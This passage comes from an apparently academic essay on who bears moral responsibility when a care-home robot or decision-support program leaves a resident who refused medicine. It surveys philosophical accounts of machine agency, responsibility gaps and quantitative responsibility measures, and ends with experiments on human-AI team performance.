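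To act wrongly, an agent must be able to act intentionally and must have moral concepts. To be responsible, it must also respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. Semler argues that neither requires consciousness, so a lack of consciousness wouldn't by itself rule out machines. But she holds that existing AI systems can't act wrongly, because they have no mental states and so don't act intentionally. On her account, if such a system controlled the care-home robot, the robot's leaving the resident's room was bad for him but didn't wrong him.

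Semler's verdict could change sooner than Hakli and Mäkelä's, because hers depends on what machines are like rather than where they came from. She assessed language models and systems trained by reinforcement learning, both of which have advanced a great deal since she wrote. List already counts sophisticated AI systems as intentional agents, because they represent how things are, have goals and act on both.

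If a later robot could act wrongly but couldn't be responsible, there might be no one to blame for what it did to the resident. This responsibility gap would be more troubling than the one a broken machine leaves, because the resident would have suffered a wrong and not just an accident.

Semler also concludes that people shouldn't delegate moral decisions to today's systems, however accurate they are, because doing so replaces a moral action with mere behaviour. This is hard to accept if the difference in accuracy is large. If a tired nurse would miss 20 of every 100 dangerous refusals and a robot only five, the 15 residents whom the robot saves from harm might not mind that its decision wasn't a moral action.

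### The robot caregiver and the guide dog

Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, requires much less of a robot. It must be autonomous in the engineers' sense. Its behaviour must be so complex that people have to explain it by a disposition or intention to do good or harm, and they must be unable to make sense of that behaviour without assuming that the robot has a responsibility to somebody. He counts a robot that meets all three requirements as a moral agent, even if it isn't conscious and only appears to have beliefs. His example is a robot caregiver that does a nurse's job and acts as though it believes it has a duty to its patients, though he says nobody yet makes such a machine.

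Sullins doesn't think a robot needs free will to be a moral agent, but Selmer Bringsjord does. Bringsjord works with a robot called PERI that can hold on to a globe, representing a good act, or drop it, representing a bad one. PERI's program determines which it does, and adding a random element would only leave the outcome to chance, so Bringsjord concludes that PERI isn't a moral agent. Sullins replies that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry program people too. Hakli and Mäkelä appeal to history to try to answer this objection.

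By Sullins's requirements, a robot that follows the Andersons' rule about refused treatment can be a moral agent to one observer and not to another. Someone who has read the rule can explain how the robot responds to any refusal without supposing that it has a duty to anyone, so to them it isn't a moral agent. Someone who has only watched the robot may be able to explain its behavior only by supposing such a duty, in which case it is one. Sullins allows for this by making moral agency depend on the level of abstraction, roughly the amount of detail at which people view the machine. But a family that asks whether the robot is to blame needs a single answer, and it shouldn't depend on whether the observer knows the rule.

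In practice he disagrees with Bryson less than this suggests. Any robot the care home could buy is less capable than his caregiver. He compares such robots with guard dogs, and says most of the praise or blame for what they do belongs to their owners and operators.

Sullins also compares robots, more generously, to guide dogs. People praise a good guide dog as well as its trainer, and he thinks the dog may deserve the praise and might even have some small responsibilities. Although no robot has a guide dog's mental abilities, he thinks some robots have more in common with the dog than with a hammer.

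Balogh (2019), in *Probing Networked Agency*, accepts that the dog is partly responsible but denies that a robot could be. A dog has a nature of its own before anybody trains it, as the lasting differences between breeds suggest, whereas people engineer all of a robot's nature. Breeding and training work on material that people didn't make, though they may look like programming. In Balogh's view, machine learning doesn't make a robot responsible, because the robot learns within conditions that its programmers set.

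Balogh argues that only a designer with intentions removes a creature's responsibility. Natural selection could count as the dog's designer, but Balogh says nobody has shown any intention behind it. Hakli and Mäkelä disagree because they think a compelled value can come from any source. This would matter for a robot whose program evolved in an artificial environment, which List mentions as a way to get AI systems with no human designer. Such a robot would still have compelled values, but Balogh would have less reason to deny that it can be responsible.

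Balogh's argument does more to show that robots aren't responsible than that dogs are. Having a nature that nobody engineered isn't enough to make an animal responsible, since a wasp has one too. As Storrs-Fox points out in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, most people don't think a dog is guilty when it dirties the carpet, because dogs can't grasp moral matters. The care-home robot can't either, so the comparison with dogs gives little reason to blame it.

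Like Bryson, Balogh worries that people would use the idea of a responsible robot to protect themselves from blame. Somebody might hijack their spouse's self-driving car, use it to kill the spouse for the life insurance, and blame the car. This is a good reason for courts to be suspicious when a defendant blames a robot, but it doesn't settle whether a robot could ever deserve blame.

### A person with a device

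Both hybrid versions of the care-home case include a human who can grasp moral matters. If the nurse works closely enough with her program, the program extends her in Hernández-Orallo and Vold's sense. The remote worker and the robot, however, are closer to two separate parties, because the robot acts on its own before and after it asks its question.

A device can change whether its user is responsible. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) say a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate in light of moral reasons, and act on the result. They imagine a man, Riku, who can't recognize other people's emotions and often doesn't notice when he has upset somebody. A helmet that detects emotions from faces and voices would let him notice, and he would become responsible for his behaviour in situations where he hadn't been before. They also imagine Reko,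 who uses an app that organizes his tasks and suggests replies to messages. The app gradually takes over until his choices are no longer his own, and his responsibility shrinks.

Riku's helmet and Reko's app seem to call for different descriptions. It is natural to count the helmet as part of the agent, since it helps to make Riku one, and to see the app as something outside Reko that holds him back. Telakivi and colleagues base this distinction on the principle that whatever gives an agent the capacities for moral agency belongs to that agent, and not on whether the device is good, as it may appear.

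The nurse could be like either man. If the program shows her dangers she couldn't have seen alone, she becomes responsible for refusals she could once have missed without blame. If it makes her choices for her, she is less responsible for them. Telakivi and colleagues say that responsibility in such cases also depends on whether the user chose to adopt the device and knew the risks. A nurse whose employer requires the program didn't choose to adopt it, so whoever made it compulsory shares the responsibility.

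### A company, a ferry and a mixed group

Hanson (2008), in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, would assign responsibility to the whole combination of human and nonhuman parts that produces an outcome, because he treats moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. He would presumably hold the nurse, program and robot responsible together in one hybrid version, and the robot and remote worker together in the other. Giere (2008), in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, objected that an object isn't morally responsible for an outcome just because it was causally necessary, even if morality is a matter of consequences. This seems right, since no one would blame the network cable for an outcome, even though the worker's answer couldn't have reached the robot without it.

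List's test is more demanding because it requires a bearer of responsibility to be able to judge what is right and wrong and act on that judgement, as well as meet the knowledge and control conditions. He thinks some companies pass, because they have procedures for judging what is permissible and acting on the result. He describes such groups as AI systems made of people instead of electronics, and infers that an electronic system could in principle pass too.

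He blames companies as well as their staff because the blame individuals deserve can fall short of the harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the whole company was sloppy about safety, but the law didn't hold anybody adequately responsible. If people recognize the company as an agent, they can blame it for the sloppiness that no individual fully accounts for.

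A group can even act on an opinion that none of its members holds, as formal results cited by List show. In an invented example, three managers must decide whether robots should handle refusals at night. They agree that this is acceptable only if the robots can recognize confusion, the remote workers are reliable and a nurse can come quickly. They vote on each condition.

| | Robots recognize confusion | Remote workers are reliable | A nurse can come quickly | Should robots handle refusals? |
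|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The home adopts the robots because each condition wins by two votes to one, although every manager thinks it shouldn't. List would say that this is the home's decision and not simply a sum of the managers' opinions. Hakli and Mäkelä's 2016 account of groups offers a reply: the members are ultimately responsible because they give the group its purpose and its way of deciding, and keep control of their own parts in what it does. Any of the three managers could have looked at the bottom row of the table and asked for another vote. This argument works well for three people in a room, but less well for a large organization in which nobody sees the whole table.

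List sets aside hybrid systems such as drones flown by remote pilots, so his comparison doesn't directly settle who is responsible in the two hybrid versions. But it suggests that the care home is a better candidate for a responsible group than either pair. The home has aims, procedures and a budget, and it can be sloppy in the way the ferry company was, while the robot and the remote worker share only one question and its answer.

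Storrs-Fox considers organizations that include AI agents among their members. He thinks such a group can understand moral matters through its human members, but is culpable for an action only if it could apply that understanding to it. People must therefore play an appropriate role in causing the action. He hasn't specified this role in detail, but an organization doesn't meet the requirement if its humans all work in a different department from the one that acted.

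He also explains why we can't always ignore the machines and blame the humans as a group. The left-handed employees of a company don't form a group agent, because they have no goals or actions apart from everyone else's. They still wouldn't form one if machines replaced all the right-handed employees. Similarly, the nurse, the manager and the remote worker might be coordinated only through the robot, and so not form a group agent without it.

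On Storrs-Fox's account, the home can be culpable in the nurse's version, because she could apply her moral judgement to whether to call a doctor. In the other version, the robot asked a human only whether the man seemed clear-headed, and the human didn't know what would follow from the answer. The home's moral understanding therefore couldn't affect the decision. The home could still be culpable for something earlier, such as buying a robot that asked for so little human input.

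The philosopher Sven Nyholm holds that robots act in collaborations that humans supervise, so he looks for the responsible person among the supervisors. In the nurse's version, that is plainly the nurse. In the other version, it can't easily be the remote worker, because someone who sees only the cases the robot refers isn't supervising it. The manager may be the supervisor if she reviews what the robot does. If nobody does, the collaboration has no supervisor for Nyholm to hold responsible.

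Hakli and Mäkelä reject responsible hybrids altogether. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, they argue that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either. Telakivi and colleagues, who include Hakli and Mäkelä, note that responsibility and the abilities it requires both come in degrees, but that most philosophers think an agent needs enough of these abilities to be responsible at all. A robot below that threshold therefore has no share of the responsibility.

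The nurse is responsible on nearly every account, though the accounts differ in her version over whether anything else shares responsibility. They differ much more in the remote worker's version. Hanson blames the worker and robot as one, Nyholm needs to find a supervisor, and Storrs-Fox asks what the people at the home could judge. Hakli and Mäkelä would examine each person's part, and might find that nobody did enough wrong to account for the harm.

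### Whether spreading responsibility leaves anyone answerable

That last possibility makes networks attractive. Luciano Floridi uses the term *distributed morality* for cases in which many actions that are morally neutral or trivial on their own add up to something good or bad. The remote worker's version could be such a case, since a programmer chose a reasonable weight, the worker gave an honest answer, and the manager signed an ordinary contract. *Is My Car Evil?* (2019) reviews other theories that don't reserve moral agency for humans, including actor-network theory, which treats people and objects as parts of the same network.

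*Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?* argues that individual accountability fails when human and algorithmic actions are so intertwined that nobody can trace the result to particular contributions. It proposes treating such a combination as a collective that might be accountable as a whole. Some systems may be this intertwined, though people often call a system too tangled to investigate when they have only failed to keep records. In the remote worker's version, the contributions can be traced. An investigator could read the question, the answer and the program's weights in the robot's log, then change the answer in a simulation to see whether the robot would have called a doctor.

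Even when a network caused the harm, it matters whether the people in it remain responsible. *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy* (2010) asks whether an extended entity could bear responsibility in addition to the individuals or in place of them. If both can be responsible, the family can blame the home for its procedures and still blame the nurse for ignoring the chart. But if the network's responsibility replaces that of the individuals, each of them can shift the blame to a network that can't answer for the harm.

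Shares of blame don't have to add up to 100 per cent. The second reading often depends on assuming that they do, so that if the robot gets 40 per cent, only 60 per cent is left for people. Suppose two nurses both read a patient's chart, know that he is in danger, and each decide not to bother calling a doctor. Neither is only half to blame because the other was there too. By the same reasoning, a manager who bought a robot she knew was unreliable isn't less to blame because the robot also contributed.

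A doctoral thesis by Porter traces responsibility for unforeseen harm to the people who decided to delegate a task to the system, even though they later neither controlled nor knew what it did. They have to justify the decision to delegate. In the care home, this would be whoever agreed to let a robot judge refusals, and that person could be blameless if the purpose was good enough and the precautions were sensible.

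But a person can be answerable without being blameworthy. After an inquiry reported in 2024 that Britain's National Health Service had given thousands of patients contaminated blood products, the prime minister and the head of NHS England apologized on behalf of the state and the service. Storrs-Fox uses the case to show how a representative can acknowledge a group's guilt when each individual's share may be small. A robot could produce the same words, but it couldn't pay compensation or feel sorry. Nobody would have reason to believe it would act differently next time unless a person had changed its program.

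The resident's family could reasonably expect the home to send a person who can explain why nobody called a doctor, apologize for it and fix what can still be fixed. The manager is the natural choice, whichever theory of groups is correct. But she can explain the robot's decision only if she can find out how it chose which refusals to refer, and she can promise a change only if she has the power to make one. If the supplier keeps the program secret and controls every update, the supplier has to send somebody too.

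## Whether the person has enough control and knowledge to be responsible

The manager who explains the robot's decision to the resident's family may not be to blame for it. Whether she or anyone else deserves blame depends on whether that person had enough control over the decision (the control condition) and knew enough about it (the knowledge condition). According to a well-known argument, for some machines no human meets either condition.

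### How a responsibility gap arises

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, uses a candle to explain how people normally assign responsibility. If a man burns down his house while using a candle in the ordinary way, he is responsible, because everybody knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, people blame the manufacturer. Control passes from the manufacturer to the operator through an operating manual, written or merely understood, from which the operator learns what to expect.

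Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning while it is in use. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which experiments with ways of walking and finds that galloping saves its battery. It then runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer didn't program it to gallop, and it isn't clear that the parents did anything wrong by switching it on. Because such a machine learns by trial and error, its makers can't remove all the errors without stopping it from learning.

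In Matthias's account, control has passed step by step from programmers to the machine and its surroundings. A programmer who writes every line can find and correct any mistake. With a neural network, programmers can only test the behaviour from outside, and if the network keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date.

Having a person check the machine's actions does not always solve the problem. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. He argues that if an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. In other cases, supervision fails because the machine has information that the supervisor lacks, or because it acts too fast.

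Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon did something that would be a war crime for a soldier, blaming the programmer or the commanding officer could be unfair, and punishing the weapon would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, but Matthias thinks that giving up learning machines isn't realistic.

Together, the two arguments come to this:

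1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts.
2. The people who build a learning machine can't predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. The people who use or supervise it can't do so either.
4. The machine can't be responsible itself.
5. When such a machine does harm, there may therefore be nobody to blame.

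Each arrangement in the care home challenges one of these premises. An ethical robot with a short, readable rule challenges the claim about builders, because a designer can read through MedEthEx's 18 cases and know what the rule requires in each. Machine-augmented human cognition challenges the claim about users, because the nurse makes the decision and may learn things from her program that she wouldn't otherwise have known. Human-assisted machine cognition also challenges that claim, but more weakly, because the remote worker controls only an answer. The manager who approved the referral rule may be easier to hold responsible than the worker.

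### What a supervisor can know

The nurse's knowledge is more doubtful than her control, because she has to judge when to believe the program. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots* (Vallor and Bekey, 2017) illustrates the problem with Watson, the IBM program that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but also answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Hospitals later used a version of Watson to suggest cancer treatments, which oncologists then checked. Both a brilliant new treatment and a mistake like "Toronto" might look wrong to an oncologist at first.

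Vallor and Bekey also ask what entitles a supervisor to override a machine that has consistently done better than people. One answer is that the supervisor may have information about the case that the machine lacks. If the nurse can see that the man is grey and sweating, and the program works only from his chart, she has a good reason to overrule it, however good its record. Her reason is much weaker if she only has a feeling that 2 per cent is too low.

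Cañas (2022), a psychologist, argues in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* that responsibility depends on supervision. When two people work together, each normally supervises the other, which is why they share responsibility for the result. Cañas applies this to people and machines, and says that without mutual supervision neither party is responsible for what the other does. On this view, the remote worker would not be responsible for the robot's decision, because the worker never sees what the robot does with the answer.

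A machine's design can change what supervising it requires. In one of Cañas's examples, a car sounds an alarm as it drifts off the road. It could hand control to the driver, who must immediately work out what is wrong. Or it could correct its own course while the driver watches and presses a green button to approve or a red one to make it try something else. In the second design, the driver has less to do but must still understand the car's manoeuvre well enough to reject a bad one.

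Cañas makes each party's responsibility depend on how well it supervises the other. Taken literally, this would reward neglect, because a manager who never looked at the robot's log would be less responsible than one who checked it every morning and missed something. It is fairer to ask what supervision a manager could reasonably have carried out, and whether she was given the time and information to do it.

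### Four gaps instead of one

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap. In a *culpability gap*, the one Matthias described, there is nobody it would be fair to blame. In a *moral accountability gap*, the people involved can't explain to one another why something happened. In a *public accountability gap*, citizens can't get an explanation from the institutions that used the system. In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who design or use a system don't know how they ought to prevent harm, or aren't able or willing to do it.

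Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. If the care home keeps a clear log and the manager understands it, she can fully explain to the family and an inspector what happened, but it may turn out that nobody was to blame. A nurse who ignored the record on her desk of an earlier collapse is to blame even if no one can explain how the program arrived at 2 per cent.

### Whether the gap is real, and whether it matters

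Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap because he thinks people's existing ways of holding one another responsible are good enough for these machines. Peter Königs also doubts that the gap is a serious problem. An everyday example gives their view some support. A man who lets a nervous dog loose in a nursery is to blame if it bites, even if he couldn't have predicted which child it would bite or when. Similarly, the family can ask who bought the robot, who tested it and who decided that one nurse was enough for the night.

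Matthias anticipates part of this reply by separating responsibility for selling a learning machine without proper warnings from responsibility for what it does on a particular occasion. If the warnings were good and the tests thorough, only the second responsibility is still in question. Matthias also points out that society already has a way to deal with harm that is nobody's fault. Nobody blames a technician on Earth for losing a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the public bears the cost.

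So a defender of the responsibility gap must explain why the harm to the resident isn't just another accident. One test is to imagine a competent nurse in the robot's place, with the same information and making the same decision. If the resident seemed clear-headed and nothing suggested danger, few people would blame her for respecting his refusal, so the robot's decision leaves no gap. But people would blame a nurse who had access to the chart and ignored his earlier collapse. If the robot did the same, blame would seem due, yet nobody would deserve it if the builders and the home had taken every reasonable precaution. The gap is real in such cases, but they are rarer than the argument suggests, because reasonable testing would usually reveal that a robot ignores charts.

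Maximilian Kiener proposes that someone can take responsibility voluntarily. For instance, the manager could promise, before the robots start work, to answer for their decisions as if they were her own. The family would have someone to turn to, and she would have a strong reason to find out what the robots do. Her promise can create duties to explain, apologize and put things right. It is less clear that the promise can make her blameworthy, because she would be answering for a mistake she didn't make.

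The wrong person might also volunteer to take responsibility for a robot. A company could put that promise into its remote workers' contracts, and a worker who needed the job would sign. Telakivi and colleagues' account of devices implies that it matters whether the worker had a real choice. Anyone who takes responsibility for a robot should also have the power to switch it off or change how it works. Without that power, the worker becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

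John Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps because machines could spare people the guilt of tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody. If two residents collapsed at once with only one nurse on duty, she might be glad not to choose between them. But the refused medicine isn't a tragic choice, because calling a doctor would have done the man little or no wrong. A home can also create tragic choices by employing too few people. If a machine then makes those choices, the owners save wages and nobody on the ward feels guilty enough to complain.

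In 2024 Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argued that human agency has always had limits like the ones that supposedly create a responsibility gap. People don't fully control what they do and, as Wilks also holds, often don't know why they did it. If responsibility required complete control and knowledge, nobody would be responsible for anything. This is a good reply to anyone who infers a gap merely because a program is opaque or unpredictable, but it doesn't show that every user, including the remote worker, has enough control and knowledge.

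### Counting the changes that would have mattered

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Matthias argues that the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. Several researchers have tried to measure the causal part of responsibility, which is how much difference a person made.

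Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start with elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have, but it would be odd to say that none of them was responsible for the victory. Any one vote would have been decisive if five of the others had gone the other way. Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of responsibility as

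1 ÷ (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. Each winning voter scores 1 in the close election, where k is 0, and 1/6 in the landslide, where k is 5. A party that wasn't a cause of the outcome scores 0.

Suppose the care home's robot may leave a resident alone only if the nurse and her program both approve. Both approve, and the resident comes to harm. Either could have prevented it by objecting, so each scores 1. Now suppose one approval is enough, and both still approve. The nurse's approval would have mattered only if the program had objected, and the same is true in reverse, so k is 1 for each and each scores 1/2. The scores add up to 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so they aren't shares of a fixed amount of responsibility.

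The second rule is more dangerous for the residents, because it takes two objections to get a doctor, yet it halves both scores. If any one of ten people could approve and all ten did, each would score 1/10. The manager who wrote that rule doesn't appear in the calculation unless somebody includes her. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that choosing what to include in a model can be difficult. In one of their examples, two children throw rocks at a bottle, and whether the second child counts as a cause depends on whether the model records whose rock arrived first.

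Chockler and Halpern deal with knowledge separately, through a *degree of blame*. This is the average of a party's degrees of responsibility across all the situations the party thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which. After they all fire, the one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

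If the nurse decides alone and believes there is a 2 per cent chance that leaving the man will cause him serious harm, her degree of blame is 0.02. If the chart should have led her to believe the chance was 30 per cent, using that belief instead gives 0.3. Chockler and Halpern give a similar example of a doctor who doesn't know about a drug's side effects, and say a lawyer could argue for using what the doctor should have known. People still have to choose which belief to use in the formula, and the family and the home are likely to disagree about that choice.

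The two measures leave out intentions and available alternatives by design. A nurse who hoped that the man would die would score the same 0.02 as one who wanted to respect his wishes. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) measures how blameworthy an action is relative to another that the party could have taken, and adjusts for what the human and the machine each knew. An investigator could use it to compare leaving the man with calling a doctor. This measure would still give the program a degree of "blameworthiness", although a program can have probabilities and options without being fit to be blamed. Chockler and Halpern's first measure can likewise give a score of 1 to something that can't be blamed, such as a loose roof tile.

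Researchers have also developed a measure, called *feasible action-space reduction*, for harm that depends on movement. It measures how much one party's action limits what others can still do, for example when a robot blocks a doorway. An earlier version worked only in toy scenarios with a fixed list of possible moves. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends it to continuous movement, and *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) applies it to groups. But a causal gap is easier to fill than the gap Matthias described. The 2025 paper treats causal responsibility as a possible prerequisite for blame, so anyone who measures it still has to establish the other conditions for blame. The measure also seems a poor fit for the care-home case, where nobody's movements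 caused the harm.

### How much of the outcome the machine leaves open

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that the 1/(k + 1) measure applies to one known set of actions and one known outcome. Someone designing a system needs to know how much its user will contribute on average, over many cases that haven't happened yet. Their measure is

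H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z).

Z is the action finally carried out, and Y is everything the machine contributes. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the machine's contribution is known, and the denominator is the initial uncertainty. Douer and Meyer attribute the remaining uncertainty to the human.

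In a simplified case, the nurse's program recommends calling a doctor on half of all occasions and leaving the resident alone on the other half. She follows 90 per cent of each kind of recommendation. Someone who doesn't know what the program recommended faces 1 bit of uncertainty about what she will do. Someone who does know faces only the uncertainty about whether this is one of the times she disagrees, which is

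−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

Her share is therefore about 0.47. The same calculation gives the other figures below.

| Recommendations the nurse follows | Her share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 0% | 0 |

The upper rows show that a nurse who disagrees with one recommendation in ten has far more influence than a 90 per cent agreement rate suggests, but a nurse who disagrees with only one in a hundred has very little.

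But the score measures who influenced the action, and a person can have a great deal of influence without exercising any judgement. The nurse scores 1 if she ignores the program and tosses a coin, since its recommendations then have no effect on what she does. She scores 0 if she always does the opposite of what it recommends, because anyone who knows the recommendation knows what she will do. She also scores 0 if she checks every recommendation carefully and agrees with all of them. Two nurses who each reject 10 per cent of recommendations both score 0.47, even if one rejects only the bad ones and the other chooses which to reject at random.

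Douer and Meyer model a weapon system that classifies objects as targets and leaves the final choice to a human operator. They assume that the operator is rational, understands the machine's abilities and weighs mistakes as its designers do. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at distinguishing targets from other objects, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent. In their model, this share is the same whether the operator has to approve each attack or can only stop it. They conclude that merely requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because the person may have a formal role but hardly any effect.

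The operator's share rises again if the operator and the designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. When the machine was three times as good as the operator, the operator's share was under 10 per cent if the operator and designers agreed. It was 40 to 50 per cent if their thresholds for calling something a target differed by more than a factor of ten. Similarly, a nurse would have good reason to rely less on a program from a company that cared too little about missed emergencies.

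Douer and Meyer suggest using a person's share to measure how meaningful human control is, but making it a target would be a mistake. In their model, the share falls as the machine gets better, so a care home could raise its nurses' share by buying a worse program.

### Testing the measure on students

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts by asking 60 students to play quality-control inspectors. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and had to accept or reject it. Defective items tended to be taller, but their heights overlapped with those of intact items. A red or green square showed how a classification system had classified the item. For half of the students the heights overlapped a lot, which made these students poor judges, and for the other half the difference was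 clearer. Every student did 100 trials with a weak system and 100 with a strong one. The first 50 trials with each system were mainly practice.

| | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|
| Poor judge, weak system | 69% | 77% |
| Poor judge, strong system | 12% | 46% |
| Good judge, weak system | 87% | 85% |
| Good judge, strong system | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were close when the system was weak. But poor judges with a strong system had almost four times the predicted share, because they overestimated their own ability and trusted the system too little. The strong system performed better alone than these students did with its help, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the coloured square. A second experiment with 30 students produced nearly the same result, a share of 43 per cent instead of the predicted 12.

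Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and measured shares, but it is based on only six averages, and a correlation can be high even when some predictions are far too low. For a care home, the more important finding is that these students had more control than the model recommended and made worse decisions as a result. If nurses did the same, more residents would come to harm, although the family would have a person with real influence to blame.

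The students' sense of their own responsibility matched their measured share well, but it depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. They judged another person in the same position much as they judged themselves. The students were looking at rectangles and nobody could get hurt, so nurses might feel more responsible for a patient than the students did for a defective item.

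### Judging a single night

An average over many evenings doesn't answer the family's question about one evening. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that the entropy measure can't be calculated for a single event. They begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which in 2011 reported losses of more than $2 billion from one trader's unauthorized deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own systems, and the chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring such a warning, since many warning systems in banks and intensive care units produce large numbers of false alarms.

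For single events, they propose two other measures, one of which concerns information. It compares what the nurse should have believed, given everything she knew, with what she should have believed from the program alone and from her own observations alone. She scores 0 if her observations added nothing to the program's information, 1 if the program added nothing to her observations, and 0.5 if each source alone supports the same belief. A careful nurse who agrees with her program therefore scores higher than before, because her own observations now count.

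The other is about how reasonable her action was. It compares the expected value of her action with that of the best action available, given what she knew. Suppose serious harm to the man counts as a loss of 100, an unnecessary call to a doctor counts as a loss of 3, and a doctor would prevent the harm. If 39 of the last 40 warnings about residents were false, the nurse might put the danger at 1 in 40. Leaving the man then has an expected loss of 2.5, which is less than 3, so ignoring the warning was the best choice and she scores 1.

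If she should have known from the chart that the danger was 10 per cent, leaving him has an expected loss of 10, compared with 3 for calling. The difference is −7, and Douer and Meyer's formula raises the number e (about 2.72) to that power, which gives a score of about 0.001. But if we measure the losses in units ten times as large, the difference becomes −0.7 and the score about 0.5. The nurse did the same thing in both calculations, so the score means little unless people agree on the units beforehand. The family could learn as much from the comparison of 10 with 3 and an explanation of why she hadn't read the chart.

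## What people do when they share a decision with a machine

Douer and Meyer's students had real influence over their decisions, but when the system was strong, they would have done better leaving the decision to it. This is awkward for anyone who wants a nurse to decide with a machine's help, because that arrangement is supposed to improve decisions and keep a person exercising judgement. Experiments have tested whether it does each of these, though most used software instead of robots and only some involved moral choices.

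### Whether the pair beats its better half

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and an AI system did a task separately and together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers.

The review compares average scores using Hedges' *g*, which gives the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But people working with AI scored 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

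| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing or making images | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

The bottom two rows matter most for the nurse. An experiment in which people did several tasks with the same kind of AI help makes them easier to understand. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine.

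Those experiments mostly used systems that are now old. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using 420 papers, few of which were in the earlier one. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse by 0.35 than whichever of the two did better alone. Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduces this gap to 0.20. AI agents did nearly all of the review, from finding papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the result agrees with the earlier review, so the shortfall was probably not just a weakness of older AI.

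In more than 95 per cent of the combinations in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. The review is therefore evidence about machine-augmented human cognition, which is the nurse's arrangement, and has little bearing on the remote worker's. It suggests that a nurse with a program will usually do better than a nurse alone, as the defenders of simple robots hope. But if the program estimates danger better than she does, her changes to its estimates will probably make them worse on average.

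Both reviews cover only performance that researchers can score. They could in principle check an estimate of the danger to a man who has refused his medicine, but there is no right answer in the same sense to how much danger would justify overriding his wish. The nurse may be much better than the program at making that second judgment. People who want her to decide for the sake of responsibility could also accept some loss of accuracy. In the hotel-review task, human involvement led to four more mistakes per hundred, which would be a serious loss if each mistake were a missed emergency.

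### Moral advice from a chatbot

A machine can also advise people on the moral question itself. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked OpenAI's chatbot in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, wording the question in several different ways. Some answers were for the sacrifice and some against, and the researchers kept three of each.

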